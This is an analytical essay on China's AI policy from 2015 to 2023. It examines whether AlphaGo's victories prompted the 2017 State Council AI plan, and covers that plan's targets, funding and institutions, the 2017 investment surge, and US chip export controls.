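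The ministries hoped customers would spend 100 billion yuan. They did not promise a sum themselves, and referred to existing budgets and research programmes. They left coordination to the joint conference of ministries that already handled Internet Plus. The plan therefore raised AI only to the second grade of attention, a dedicated plan.

### AI's rank in early March 2016

Just before the match, AI was still at the first grade. The State Council had mentioned it and made four agencies responsible for it, but had not issued an AI plan. Some general research funding must have reached AI laboratories, but the government had not publicly committed any money specifically to AI. The ministries coordinated their AI work only as part of Internet Plus, and Xi had mentioned AI only when talking about robots. The government may have been preparing a dedicated plan.

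Other evidence also suggests that AI was a low priority. Yujia He notes that the premier's annual report to the legislature did not mention AI until March 2017. In his proposals, written shortly after AlphaGo's victory, Deng was still asking the government for a national design for AI, a Chinese DARPA, and an AI laboratory modelled on Los Alamos, where American scientists had built the atomic bomb. China's government had become interested in AI before AlphaGo for economic reasons, but it did not yet treat AI as more important than the other technologies on its list.

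## Whether AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment

A Sputnik moment is a rival's visible technical success that shocks a state into starting a large programme of its own. Many accounts of Chinese AI policy describe AlphaGo's victories as China's Sputnik moment. If they are right, Western warnings about AI may have influenced Beijing indirectly, because Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, find its first major backer. This indirect influence mattered little before ChatGPT if AlphaGo made little difference to Chinese policy.

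### The matches against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, three games to none in Wuzhen, a town in eastern China.

Go has more possible positions than the known universe has atoms, so a computer cannot check every line of play. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to judge who was winning, and it improved by playing against itself. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had relied on fast custom hardware and advice from champion players. Governments had a reason to pay attention to AlphaGo because a program that learned for itself might be useful for much more than games.

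Go also has a special place in Chinese culture. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, writes in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that it was one of four arts every scholar in ancient China had to master, and that people believe the game is more than 2,500 years old. He also writes that more than 280 million people in China watched the match against Lee Sedol. He gives no source, and Metz, Weise and colleagues put the entire audience at 200 million, so at least one of these figures is doubtful.

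Far fewer people in China could watch Ke Jie lose. De Seta's *CHINA.AI* (2020) reports that the authorities banned Chinese websites from covering the match live in any form, including text commentary and photographs. De Seta thinks officials were probably worried about national pride. Some people watched on foreign sites or replayed the moves on their own boards. The government lifted the ban in September 2018.

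Chinese alarm seems to have been greater after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 than after it beat Ke Jie in 2017. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's AI Business Ready to Lead the World* (2017) describes Chinese reactions to Lee's defeat as generally negative and the mood after Ke's as more optimistic. Qian Jianlun, who taught Go to preschoolers in Wuzhen, felt a sense of crisis in 2016. A year later, according to MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*, he no longer cared who won and was thinking about how AI could help people.

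Some senior scientists were calm from the start. On 10 March 2016, the day after AlphaGo's first win, Science and Technology Daily (2016) published reactions from members of China's national advisory body, which was then in session. The physicist Pan Jianwei expected computers to win eventually at anything with clear rules, but denied that there would be a "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence escapes human control. The computer scientist Lin Huimin warned against exaggerating the result. Others were more excited. Yi Jianqiang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences thought the match might act as a detonator for AI research, and Xin Yingmei, a software executive, said 2016 could be called the first year of AI.

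### Who first spoke of a Sputnik moment

The comparison became popular after a New York Times report of 20 July 2017, the day the State Council released the 2017 plan. AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017) reproduces the report. Two unnamed professors who had advised the government told the newspaper that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on Chinese politicians. According to the report, they also thought AlphaGo, "a sort of Sputnik moment", had opened the way for new funding. The report doesn't put the phrase in quotation marks, so the comparison may have been the reporter's own.

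Two professors, probably the same ones, had already told the newspaper in May that China was preparing a national AI programme likely to cost billions of dollars. That article, *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?* (Mozur and Markoff, 2017), also quotes a named professor, Zha Hongbin of Peking University, who said that after AlphaGo "the content of government discussions got much wider and more concrete". Zha added that the government created a project on brain-inspired computing shortly afterwards, but nobody in the article mentioned Sputnik.

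Other writers soon dropped the words "a sort of". Four days after the July report, Clark (2017) wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI Issue 52*, that "AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment" and had helped to provoke the plan. In August an article on the website of CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, compared AlphaGo with the 1957 Soviet launch, again citing the two professors. Kai-Fu Lee's book then brought the idea to a much larger audience. He was more careful than many who repeated it, writing that the buzz in China "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik". By January 2019, Newsweek (2019) had cited him for the claim that Ke Jie's defeat was the Sputnik moment.

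The Sputnik comparison is often repeated, but it rests on very few witnesses. The professors were in a position to know what officials had said, but they worked in a field that stood to gain from the new money. Kai-Fu Lee runs a fund that invests in AI companies, and his clearest statement is that the first match "lit a fire under the Chinese technology community". That may well be true of investors and founders, but it doesn't show that the State Council reacted the same way.

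Calling AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment could mean that it started the country's AI policy, sped it up, or helped people who already wanted such a policy win support. The history of the 2017 plan supports some of these claims more than others.

| Date | Work on the plan | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | | DeepMind announces AlphaGo in *Nature* |
| March 2016 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering is launching "AI 2.0" | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
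| July 2016 | Senior academicians propose a national AI programme | |
| September 2016 | The academy's expert committee meets | |
| October to December 2016 | | The Obama administration publishes its AI reports |
| March 2017 | The science minister says that the plan is being drafted | |
| May 2017 | | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| June 2017 | The science minister says that the draft is finished | |
| July 2017 | The State Council completes the plan on 8 July and releases it on 20 July | |

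### Whether AlphaGo started the policy

The State Council had included AI as an item in its Internet Plus opinions eight months before the match, so AlphaGo did not start China's AI policy as a whole. It is harder to say whether AlphaGo prompted the much bigger 2017 plan.

The government's account begins in July 2016, four months after Lee Sedol's defeat. Li Meng, a vice-minister of science, said at a briefing published by the State Council Information Office (2017) that Xu Kuangdi and other academicians had proposed a major national AI programme that month. The leadership quickly accepted the idea and ordered a development plan and a large research project. The science ministry, the NDRC and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body of senior engineers, then wrote the plan with other agencies under Vice Premier Liu Yandong. Li said the academy had already done a great deal of research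 by then.

That research was part of a project called AI 2.0, led by Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at the academy. On 10 March 2016, Science and Technology Daily quoted him as saying, with a laugh, that AlphaGo's win showed AI had got stronger, and that the academy was already launching an AI 2.0 plan to seize "the technological high ground" of the era. Such a project can't be set up overnight, so the match cannot have started it. But DeepMind had announced AlphaGo six weeks earlier, and the academy could have been reacting to that.

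Much of the substance of the 2017 plan came from AI 2.0. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) describes a meeting of the project's new expert committee on 1 September 2016. By then the science ministry had asked the academy for a strategy on how China could lead in AI by 2030. The experts divided the work into AI based on big data, group intelligence, reasoning across different media, hybrids of human and machine intelligence, unmanned systems, and new applications. The ministry's Wang Zhigang named the first five as the main directions of AI when he explained the finished plan to Xinhua in July 2017, in an interview carried by Huanqiu.

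Pan set out his reasoning in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* in December 2016. His main argument was that AI succeeds when it suits the information available at the time. Japan spent $850 million on an intelligent computer between 1982 and 1992 without a breakthrough. Search engines and big data overtook Cyc, an American project to build an encyclopedia of common sense by hand. Pan thought AI now had better prospects because phones, sensors and networks were producing enormous amounts of data, and cities, hospitals and factories wanted to use it. He noted that more than 330 Chinese cities were trying to become "intelligent cities".

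AlphaGo plays a small part in this argument. Pan mentions it as a breakthrough that raised expectations, in a passage that also refers to Stephen Hawking's warnings, and later as an example of turning big data into knowledge. He then describes DeepMind's software for saving electricity in Google's data centres and says many Chinese data centres need something similar. He did not take AlphaGo as a sign that AGI was near, since he thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years. A month later, the editorial *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2017) made the same case for AI 2.0 without mentioning AlphaGo. Both texts came after the leadership had approved the programme, so they may not show exactly how its backers had argued for it in private.

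There is also a hint that the work began before anyone outside DeepMind knew what AlphaGo could do. In 2020 the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published "Towards a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China", with Pan as its corresponding author, according to USTC's *A Panorama of AI in China*. Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China’s New Generation of AI* (2020) reports that many of the contributors had helped make the 2017 plan, and gives the plan's dates as 2015–2030. It does not explain why they start in 2015. The academy may have begun its research that year, the contributors may have been counting from the Internet Plus opinions, or the date could just be a convenient way to make a fifteen-year period. If the research did begin in 2015, AlphaGo cannot have inspired it, but the dates alone do not establish that.

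### Whether AlphaGo sped it up

AlphaGo may have sped up the 2017 AI plan, which was completed quickly by Chinese standards. The State Council issued it a year after the academicians' proposal, whereas the national science plan of July 2016 had taken about two years to draft. But the science plan covered far more ground, and the AI plan could draw on work the academy had done.

AI also became a higher scientific priority during this time. In March 2017 the science minister, Wan Gang, described 15 major projects that the government had been planning since 2016 and meant to complete by 2030. *Major science innovation projects set for this year* (Zhang, 2017) lists quantum computing, brain research and advanced robotics among them, but does not mention an AI project. Four months later Wang told Xinhua that one would be added. The planners therefore seem to have added AI after drawing up their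 original list, and Lee Sedol's defeat came at about the right time to affect that decision. So did the academicians' proposal, which would have carried some weight even without the match.

Wang did not mention AlphaGo in the interview. He gave other reasons for the plan: mobile internet, big data, faster computers, economic demand and other countries' efforts to get ahead. This omission is only weak evidence against AlphaGo's influence. A Chinese official had little reason to credit an American company's program for a national strategy, especially two months after the authorities had banned live coverage of its victory over Ke Jie. Zha and the unnamed professors could speak more freely about AlphaGo.

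The match against Ke Jie is easier to rule out. It ended on 27 May 2017, and the State Council completed the plan six weeks later, on 8 July. South China Morning Post's *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan* (2017) shows that Wan was already discussing the draft in March, about ten weeks before the match began, and expected to publish it soon after that month's session of the legislature. The newspaper's *Beijing to set out artificial intelligence development plan up to 2030* reports him saying on 29 June that the draft was finished but not yet public. The plan therefore came out later than he had expected in March, which makes it hard to argue that Ke Jie's defeat sped it up. At most, the match may have led officials to change some wording or made it easier for them to get attention for the release.

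### Whether AlphaGo helped the people already asking for a policy

The evidence is better for the more modest claim that AlphaGo helped people who already supported AI. On 10 March 2016, Beijing Review's *China Expects Greater AI Support* (2016) called AlphaGo's first win "heartening news" for those lobbying for state support at that month's political meetings. One of them, Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek, said that AI would be widely used within three to five years and that China had to seize the opportunity. Pan promoted AI 2.0 in much the same way that week.

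A year later, on 6 March 2017, Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi and a member of the legislature, cited AlphaGo's success when he asked the government for a national AI strategy (Liu 2017, *NPC deputy calls for national strategy to develop AI*). The science ministry was already working on one, so Lei's speech can't have caused the plan, but it shows that AlphaGo had become a standard argument for state support.

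Robin Li's experience suggests how much the argument may have helped the academicians. After his 2015 proposal, AI was only the last item in an internet policy. The academicians made a similar request in July 2016, and the leadership soon gave them both a plan and a project. AlphaGo's victory was the most obvious change between the two proposals, but not the only one. The second proposal came from senior engineers who advised the state rather than from a company that stood to benefit. Private investment in AI was also growing, and Pan cites a report that the total for the first half of 2016 had already exceeded that for all of 2015.

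AlphaGo's influence is easy to overstate. In February 2017 the NDRC promised to fund a national deep-learning laboratory at Baidu. Robin Li had made his proposal before AlphaGo was famous, although Quartz described the laboratory as clearly modelled on DeepMind.

Li Meng also said that Xi Jinping had given several written instructions on AI, saying that it would profoundly change human life and the world and telling officials to move quickly and get ahead. Li gave no dates for the instructions. If Xi wrote them soon after the match, AlphaGo may have influenced him directly, but they could also have followed the academicians' proposal. They show that by July 2017 Xi was treating AI as important in its own right, which he had not done in his 2014 speech about robots.

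### The Obama administration's reports

Some analysts trace China's AI strategy to a different American trigger, a set of reports on the future of AI that the Obama administration published in late 2016. One was a 58-page white paper, which Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* says came out nine months before the Chinese plan. According to the white paper, the US government's unclassified spending on AI was about $1 billion a year. *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent* (Metz, 2018) calls the Chinese plan "remarkably similar" to the American reports. It quotes Elsa Kania, an analyst who helped translate the plan, as saying that the reports were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy.

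The American reports cannot explain how the plan began. The academicians made their proposal in July 2016, and by 1 September, a month before the first of those reports, the academy's committee was planning the strategy to 2030. The committee had already chosen the research directions that later appeared in the plan.

The reports could still have affected the drafting, which continued for months after they came out. The committee's September list was about technology, so the officials may have looked to Washington for ideas on jobs, regulation and public spending. The reports may also have made the work seem more urgent. Wang said in 2017 that the major developed countries saw AI as a way to strengthen their economies and security and were stepping up their planning. He did not name the United States, but it was an obvious example.

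### What Sputnik did in the United States

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that it frightened Americans into action by showing that rockets were a critical technology and that the United States was behind. On this view, Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo taught China the same two lessons about AI. AlphaGo did make both points much more vivid, but Chinese officials had called AI important before the match, if less emphatically, and they already knew that foreign companies were ahead in many technologies.

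The American government reacted faster and more visibly to Sputnik than China's did to AlphaGo. Within a year of the launch, Congress had created NASA and voted large sums for science education. China's State Council took 16 months after Lee Sedol's defeat to issue its plan. The ministries' three-year AI plan came out sooner, but it promised no new money.

The politics also differed. Americans could see Sputnik cross the night sky, and public anxiety put pressure on Washington to respond. Chinese leaders faced no such pressure, and they kept the match off Chinese screens when China's own champion played AlphaGo. South Korea's reaction to AlphaGo may be closer to the American reaction to Sputnik. De Seta says the match against Lee Sedol spurred the South Korean government to put 1 trillion won (somewhat under $1 billion) into AI research.

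The American space programme began before Sputnik. The United States had announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite, and was still working on one when the Soviet Union launched one first. Sputnik turned a modest programme into a national priority. AlphaGo probably did something similar for AI in China, but on a smaller scale and with much more help from people who were already asking for a national programme.

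## What the 2017 plan said, and what was done about it

In the 2017 plan, the State Council set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Much of the plan lists technologies and uses, from brain-inspired chips to smart orchards, but it opens with the reasons for this goal. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council considered AI "a new focus of international competition" and a new engine for a slowing economy. It pointed to the AI strategies of developed countries without naming the United States, as did Wang Zhigang when he explained the plan to Xinhua.

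Officials also hoped that AI would help with domestic problems such as an ageing population, pollution and overstretched hospitals. They had less benign uses in mind too, writing that AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and would be irreplaceable in keeping society stable.

In the plan, the State Council wrote that China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents, led in speech and image recognition, and had plenty of data and customers. But it acknowledged that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, was well behind in core algorithms, high-end chips and software, and had far too few top researchers.

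### Three stages to 2030

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and policies in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, and some technologies that lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws, and the ability to assess and control AI's safety |
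| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws and ethical norms |

A trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion. The sums are targets for the size of an industry, though people sometimes mistake them for government spending. To meet them, the core industry would have to grow by about 22 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and by 20 percent a year after that. The State Council did not define "related industries", so officials could reach the largest targets partly by counting more businesses as related.

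The 2017 plan promised no specific sum. Its chapter on resources told officials to make full use of existing funds and to let the market take the lead in allocating money.

### The research list and the single mention of AGI

The State Council spread its research priorities across eight areas of basic theory and eight key technologies, and did not single out the approach that turned out to matter most. Five of the theory areas came from the Chinese Academy of Engineering's AI 2.0 project, and the other three were advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. Deep reinforcement learning, which had helped AlphaGo win, was one of nine topics under advanced machine learning. Natural language processing, the field that later produced ChatGPT, was listed last among the key technologies.

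The plan mentions AGI at most once. At the end of the first entry in a box on basic theories, the State Council asks for research on "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which may mean AGI. DigiChina's translators rendered the phrase as "common AI", so readers of the English version would not notice a reference to AGI. The State Council set no deadline, target or budget for this research.

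The planners were slightly more ambitious than a count of the phrase suggests. They also wanted machines with better senses than people, AI that generalises well, and "hybrid" systems (people and machines working together) whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. An AGI would need these abilities, among others, but the planners listed them separately, in a document that also covers drones and smart watches, and never suggested that one general system might be worth more than all the rest.

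### The armed forces and the police

Cooperation between the military and civilians is one of the plan's six main tasks. The State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, war games and defence equipment. It called for regular contact between universities, companies, research institutes and arms makers, and encouraged strong civilian researchers to join defence projects. It also wanted military research put to civilian use. The plan's section on this cooperation is only a paragraph long and has no measurable targets.

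A separate passage on policing calls for products that combine video analysis with biometric identification, for use in criminal investigations, counter-terrorism and the general management of neighbourhoods. The police were already installing facial recognition across the country.

### Safety, law and ethics

The State Council wrote that AI might destroy jobs, invade privacy, upset legal and ethical norms, and disturb international relations. It wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", a phrase Chinese leaders have used ever since. It told officials to concentrate on employment in the short term and on social ethics in the longer term. It asked for rules on who is liable when an AI system causes harm, a code of conduct for developers, and supervision of both the design of algorithms and their use.

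The State Council came closer to the fears of Western safety advocates when it said that China would work with other countries to study major international problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision." It did not explain what it meant by alienation. The Chinese word, *yihua* (异化), is also the usual translation of Marx's term for people's own creations coming to dominate them, so the phrase probably refers to robots escaping human control. In 2015, Vice President Li Yuanchao had left this problem off his list of unsolved questions in robotics. By 2017 someone drafting the plan evidently thought it was worth mentioning, but the phrase is too short to show whether the idea came from Western advocates, Chinese scientists or science fiction.

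### Three readings of the plan

Rogier Creemers, of Leiden University's Asia centre, and colleagues translated the plan and published three interpretations of it in August 2017. Creemers thought it was "not a moonshot", because the Apollo programme had one clear goal, whereas the AI plan had dozens, with little indication of how to reach them. He saw it as a legacy of central planning, in which the party identifies the main problem of the age and derives smaller problems from it. At the time, the main problem was that China's productivity lagged behind its people's material needs. On this view, AI was a tool for jobs such as containing the cost of health care and making civil servants more accountable, and had little to do with world domination.

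Paul Triolo and Graham Webster stressed the interests of the science ministry, which was losing influence. They noted that the plan tied AI to virtually every other notable science programme and put a new implementation office inside the ministry. They doubted that officials and government scientists would lead China's AI development, because private companies had the data and could pay for the best people. They thought China would probably be among the leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, but perhaps not because of the plan.

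Elsa Kania took the ambition more seriously. She thought China might lead the world in AI, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process", and that its government could devote massive amounts of money, data and talent to this. She pointed to the planners' interest in research that might change the field, such as brain-inspired computing. The science ministry's presentation of the plan is closer to her reading. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Vice Minister Wang Zhigang calls the plan a major step towards making China a global leader in science and technology.

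These readings are mostly compatible. A ministry can promote a national ambition partly for its own benefit, and the government can pursue that ambition with the ordinary tools of central planning. The readings differ mainly on how much the state would do, which became clearer over the next eighteen months.

### Committees and targets

The science ministry held a kick-off meeting for the plan on 15 November 2017 and set up a promotion office and an advisory committee. The office had members from 15 ministries and commissions. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) reports that three organisations from the People's Liberation Army also had seats in the office. Pan Yunhe, who had led AI 2.0, headed the 27-person committee. Pan and 16 other members belonged to China's national academies of science or engineering, and five members came from companies: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent,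 iFlytek and the chip start-up Horizon Robotics. Horizon's representative was its founder, Yu Kai, formerly of Baidu.

The committee seems to have done little as a group. CSET found Chinese reports of only two events that all its members attended, the kick-off meeting and a conference in February 2019. The promotion office had more formal power, but it belonged to one of the smaller ministries, and the NDRC and the finance ministry still set overall investment in high technology.

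The science ministry also named a "national team" of companies and gave each a field. Alibaba got smart cities, Baidu self-driving cars, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech recognition. All four were already working in these fields, and New America remarks that officials seemed keen to take credit for that work.

In December 2017 MIIT issued a three-year action plan with much more precise targets than the State Council's. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of it includes these goals for 2020:

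- Facial recognition systems should identify people correctly more than 90 percent of the time in complex, moving scenes.
- Chinese speech recognition should be 96 percent accurate on average.
- Translation between Chinese and English should be more than 85 percent accurate.
- A chip for AI in data centres should perform 128 trillion calculations per second.
- More than 90 percent of the television market should consist of smart televisions.

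Officials can check targets like these, so the document is better evidence of serious intent than a promise to lead the world. Every product on its list does a particular job, which shows what MIIT thought AI was in 2017.

### How much money the state committed

The central government published no total for its spending on AI research, so outsiders can only add up partial figures. The science ministry set aside more than $100 million for medical devices that use AI. The NDRC chose 14 AI projects to support in 2018, including Alibaba's "City Brain" for managing traffic and other city services. Six of them involved computer vision, face recognition or voice recognition. In April 2018, the education ministry issued an action plan for universities.

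Local governments joined in quickly. Shanghai, Tianjin, Chengdu and several provinces wrote AI plans of their own, and a development zone in Wuhan promised 200 million yuan (about $32 million) a year to recruit talent and support innovation. Beijing announced a large AI industrial park in January 2018, but New America could see no major resources behind it.

The government already had investment funds. Singer and Sheehan explain that the state had been building its own venture capital system since 2005, and created an average of 238 new funds a year between 2013 and 2018. The 2017 plan redirected these funds towards AI, and they could reach inland regions that private investors usually avoided. This probably made it easier for AI companies to raise state money, but nobody can tell how much of that money would have gone to similar companies without the plan.

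The known amounts are small compared with what China was spending elsewhere. New America puts investment in memory chips and chip factories at more than $40 billion. Alibaba planned to spend $15 billion on a research academy with a strong emphasis on AI. New America thinks it very likely that Chinese companies together spent more on AI research than the government did. Kania was right that the plan would bring action, but by 2018 there was no public sign of the massive sums she had thought possible.

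### What Xi Jinping said, and when

Xi mentioned AI in his report to the party congress in October 2017, and viewers of his televised New Year's greeting for 2018 spotted two books on AI on his shelves. The strongest evidence came on 31 October 2018, when the Politburo held its first study session on AI. Gao Wen, a Peking University computer scientist who sat on the advisory committee, gave the lecture.

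DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of Xinhua's report on the session shows that Xi followed the 2017 plan closely. He called AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning it would pull other industries along. He said faster development was "an important strategic handhold" in the global competition over science and technology. He asked scientists to venture into the "no man's land" at the frontier, and said that China must control the core technologies itself. Most of the speech was about factories, hospitals, schools, care for the elderly and public security. On risk, he told officials to analyse and prevent potential dangers and to keep AI controllable. He did not mention AGI or machines that surpass people.

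The session shows that AI mattered to the leadership, but other subjects did too. CSET notes that the Politburo under Xi has held study sessions about every six weeks. At that rate, it would have held more than fifty on other subjects before it returned to AI in April 2025.

Xi's interest had begun earlier. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, a lecture to the standing committee of China's legislature, dates one of Xi's statements to July 2016. That statement, about AI changing human life and the world, closely matches the undated written instructions that Vice-minister Li Meng had described. The State Council put a version of it in the first sentence of the 2017 plan. Senior academicians also proposed a national AI programme in July 2016, so Xi was more likely responding to them than directly to AlphaGo's victory in March.

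### The investment surge of 2017

Chinese companies received 11 percent of the world's investment in AI start-ups in 2016 and 48 percent in 2017, according to figures cited by Singer and Sheehan. American companies received 38 percent in 2017. MIT Technology Review's *China's AI startups scored more funding than America's last year*, citing the research firm CB Insights, gives the world total for 2017 as $15.2 billion, 141 percent more than in 2016. Together these figures imply that investment in Chinese AI start-ups grew about tenfold in a year, from roughly $0.7 billion to $7.3 billion.

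The plan may not have caused the rise in investment in 2017, although CB Insights said, as Machine Learning Times reports, that China was "aggressively executing a thoroughly-designed vision for AI". The State Council did not release the plan until 20 July, and large investments take time to negotiate. New America reports that the number of deals had begun to rise in early 2017. Investors could have anticipated the plan, since the science minister had announced in March that it was coming, but they also had other reasons to invest. Tan complained that venture capital funds, companies and local governments had "swarmed like bees" into AI after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, more than a year before the plan.

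The surge also depended on very few companies. ABI Research's *Chinese AI Startups Overtake American Peers for Venture Capital Investments* (2018) counts only 19 Chinese investments in 2017, worth $4.9 billion, against 155 American ones worth $4.4 billion. The average Chinese deal was about nine times as large. ByteDance, which owns the news app Toutiao and the video app Douyin, received the most, and had raised over $3 billion. ABI Research doesn't say how much of this came in 2017. If all of it did, removing ByteDance would cut China's share of the world total from 46 percent to about 25 percent. ByteDance used AI to choose what its users saw, and the popularity of its apps gave investors a reason to fund it with or without the State Council's plan.

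Government policy matters more for the next largest group, the facial recognition companies. *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding* (Peng, 2018) reports that Face++ raised $460 million, SenseTime $410 million and CloudWalk $375 million. They were selling to China's $15 billion security camera market, and public agencies were among the main users of their technology. The state helped these companies by buying their products as well as by publishing the plan. It had started buying before the plan came out in July 2017, so it would have kept buying without the plan, though perhaps on a smaller scale.

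New America ranks the internet giants first among the causes of the surge, because they had realised that AI could make use of their huge stores of data. Founders with foreign degrees come second, followed by newer entrepreneurs and companies spun off from state research institutes. New America lists government support only as one of several conditions that made China attractive, and mainly argues that the state was taking advantage of a surge that private companies had started. American investors did the same, and Peng reports that they backed 20 deals with Chinese AI start-ups in 2017, twice as many as the year before.

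ABI Research's *China's AI Ambition Gets a Reality Check* found that the United States had regained first place in its 2018 survey, while the plan was still in force. If the plan had been the main cause of China's lead, the lead should have lasted at least as long as the plan. This evidence is fairly weak, since a few giant deals can move the totals in either direction, but it suggests that China's share in 2017 was unusually high. The plan may well have encouraged investors in the second half of 2017, though it probably explains only a small part of the jump from 11 to 48 percent.

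### The grade of attention AI had reached by 2018

By the end of 2018 AI had reached the fifth and highest grade, the top leader's own words. Xi had spoken about it at length in a setting that party staff reserve for his priorities, and this time he treated AI as the main subject rather than as a way to make better robots. The two grades below were weaker. The state had committed money, but the visible sums were modest and scattered across many programmes. The promotion office could convene 15 ministries, but the science ministry had limited power to make the stronger ones cooperate.

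### How Washington read the plan

Many Americans read the plan as a declaration of a race. According to Transformer, an article in *The Atlantic*, sponsored by the defence contractor Booz Allen and written with CSIS, compared the contest over AI with the space race and said it might matter even more. Politicians in Washington were already debating whether to screen Chinese investments in Silicon Valley more strictly, and the State Council's encouragement to buy foreign AI companies was unlikely to reassure them. American companies soon found the plan useful. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The plan does not support Sam Altman's 2017 claim that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project". It mentions general AI only once, in a request for mathematical theory. In early 2018 New America complained of "numerous unfounded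 reports" that China had already overtaken the United States, when China's own planners were mostly worried about how far behind they were.

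## US chip controls and the fear of being cut off

The State Council admitted in its 2017 plan that China was well behind in high-end chips. Since 2018 the United States has exploited this weakness with export controls that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Some people think Beijing learned from the controls how much AI mattered. If so, China may have picked up Western fears about AI from American policy, because some of the officials behind the 2022 controls took advanced AI very seriously.

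### Why China depends on foreign chips

A chokepoint technology is one that China must buy abroad, so a foreign government can cut off the supply. Chinese officials call this danger *qia bozi* (卡脖子), or "being seized by the neck."

Chips are a chokepoint for large AI models because training them takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 forerunner of ChatGPT, needed about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. A single A100, Nvidia's best AI chip at the time, would take about 80 years to perform them running at 40 percent of its top speed. A thousand A100s could finish in a month, but only if they exchanged results quickly, so the speed of the links between chips also matters.

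China designs its own AI chips but has trouble making good ones in large numbers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and it has never shipped one to China. Chinese factories can partly make up for this with older machines, but they work more slowly and waste more. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) put the best Chinese chips about five years behind the leaders. Washington can also apply its controls to factories outside the United States because, according to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, all high-end chips have some direct or indirect connection to the country.

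### ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies for seven years from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. ZTE had broken sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and then lied about disciplining the staff responsible. Because it relied on American chips, ZTE had to stop its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after Xi raised the matter with Trump and ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its management.

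The ban made the danger of dependence very clear, though it had nothing to do with AI. Three days after it began, Science and Technology Daily started a series on 35 technologies that China could not yet make for itself, beginning with lithography machines and chips. The only AI in the series was control algorithms for robots. At the end of May, Xi told the science academies that China could not get key core technologies by asking, buying or begging. In April 2016, before the ban, he had called reliance on others for the internet's core technology China's greatest hidden danger.

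The Commerce Department next put Huawei, a much bigger telecoms company, on the Entity List in May 2019, so American companies needed a licence to supply it. A year later the department extended the restriction to foreign factories that used American tools, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips. Huawei survived the restrictions, which had looked fatal according to openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism*. It turned to Chinese suppliers and became the country's most important designer of AI chips. In August 2023 it released a phone with a fairly advanced processor made in China.

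Within two weeks of the listing, China's Commerce Ministry announced its own blacklist for foreign companies that cut off supplies to Chinese ones. The government also responded by funding a domestic chip industry, which cost more.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

On 7 October 2022, the United States moved from punishing companies to restricting China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, required licences for advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and equipment that Chinese factories could use to make advanced chips (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Americans also needed a licence to help those factories. BIS said it would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Fortune (2022) that the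 bans were much tougher than anything Trump had imposed.

BIS restricted chips that met two conditions. A chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. The A100 narrowly met both conditions. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and it performs 624 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992.

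Nvidia soon found a way around the controls. It slowed a chip's links to other chips to 400 gigabytes per second, left its arithmetic speed unchanged, and sold it in China as the A800. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by replacing the test of link speed with one of performance relative to a chip's size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 on the old measure of arithmetic performance but has large, fast memory, so it is weak for training models and quite good for running them.

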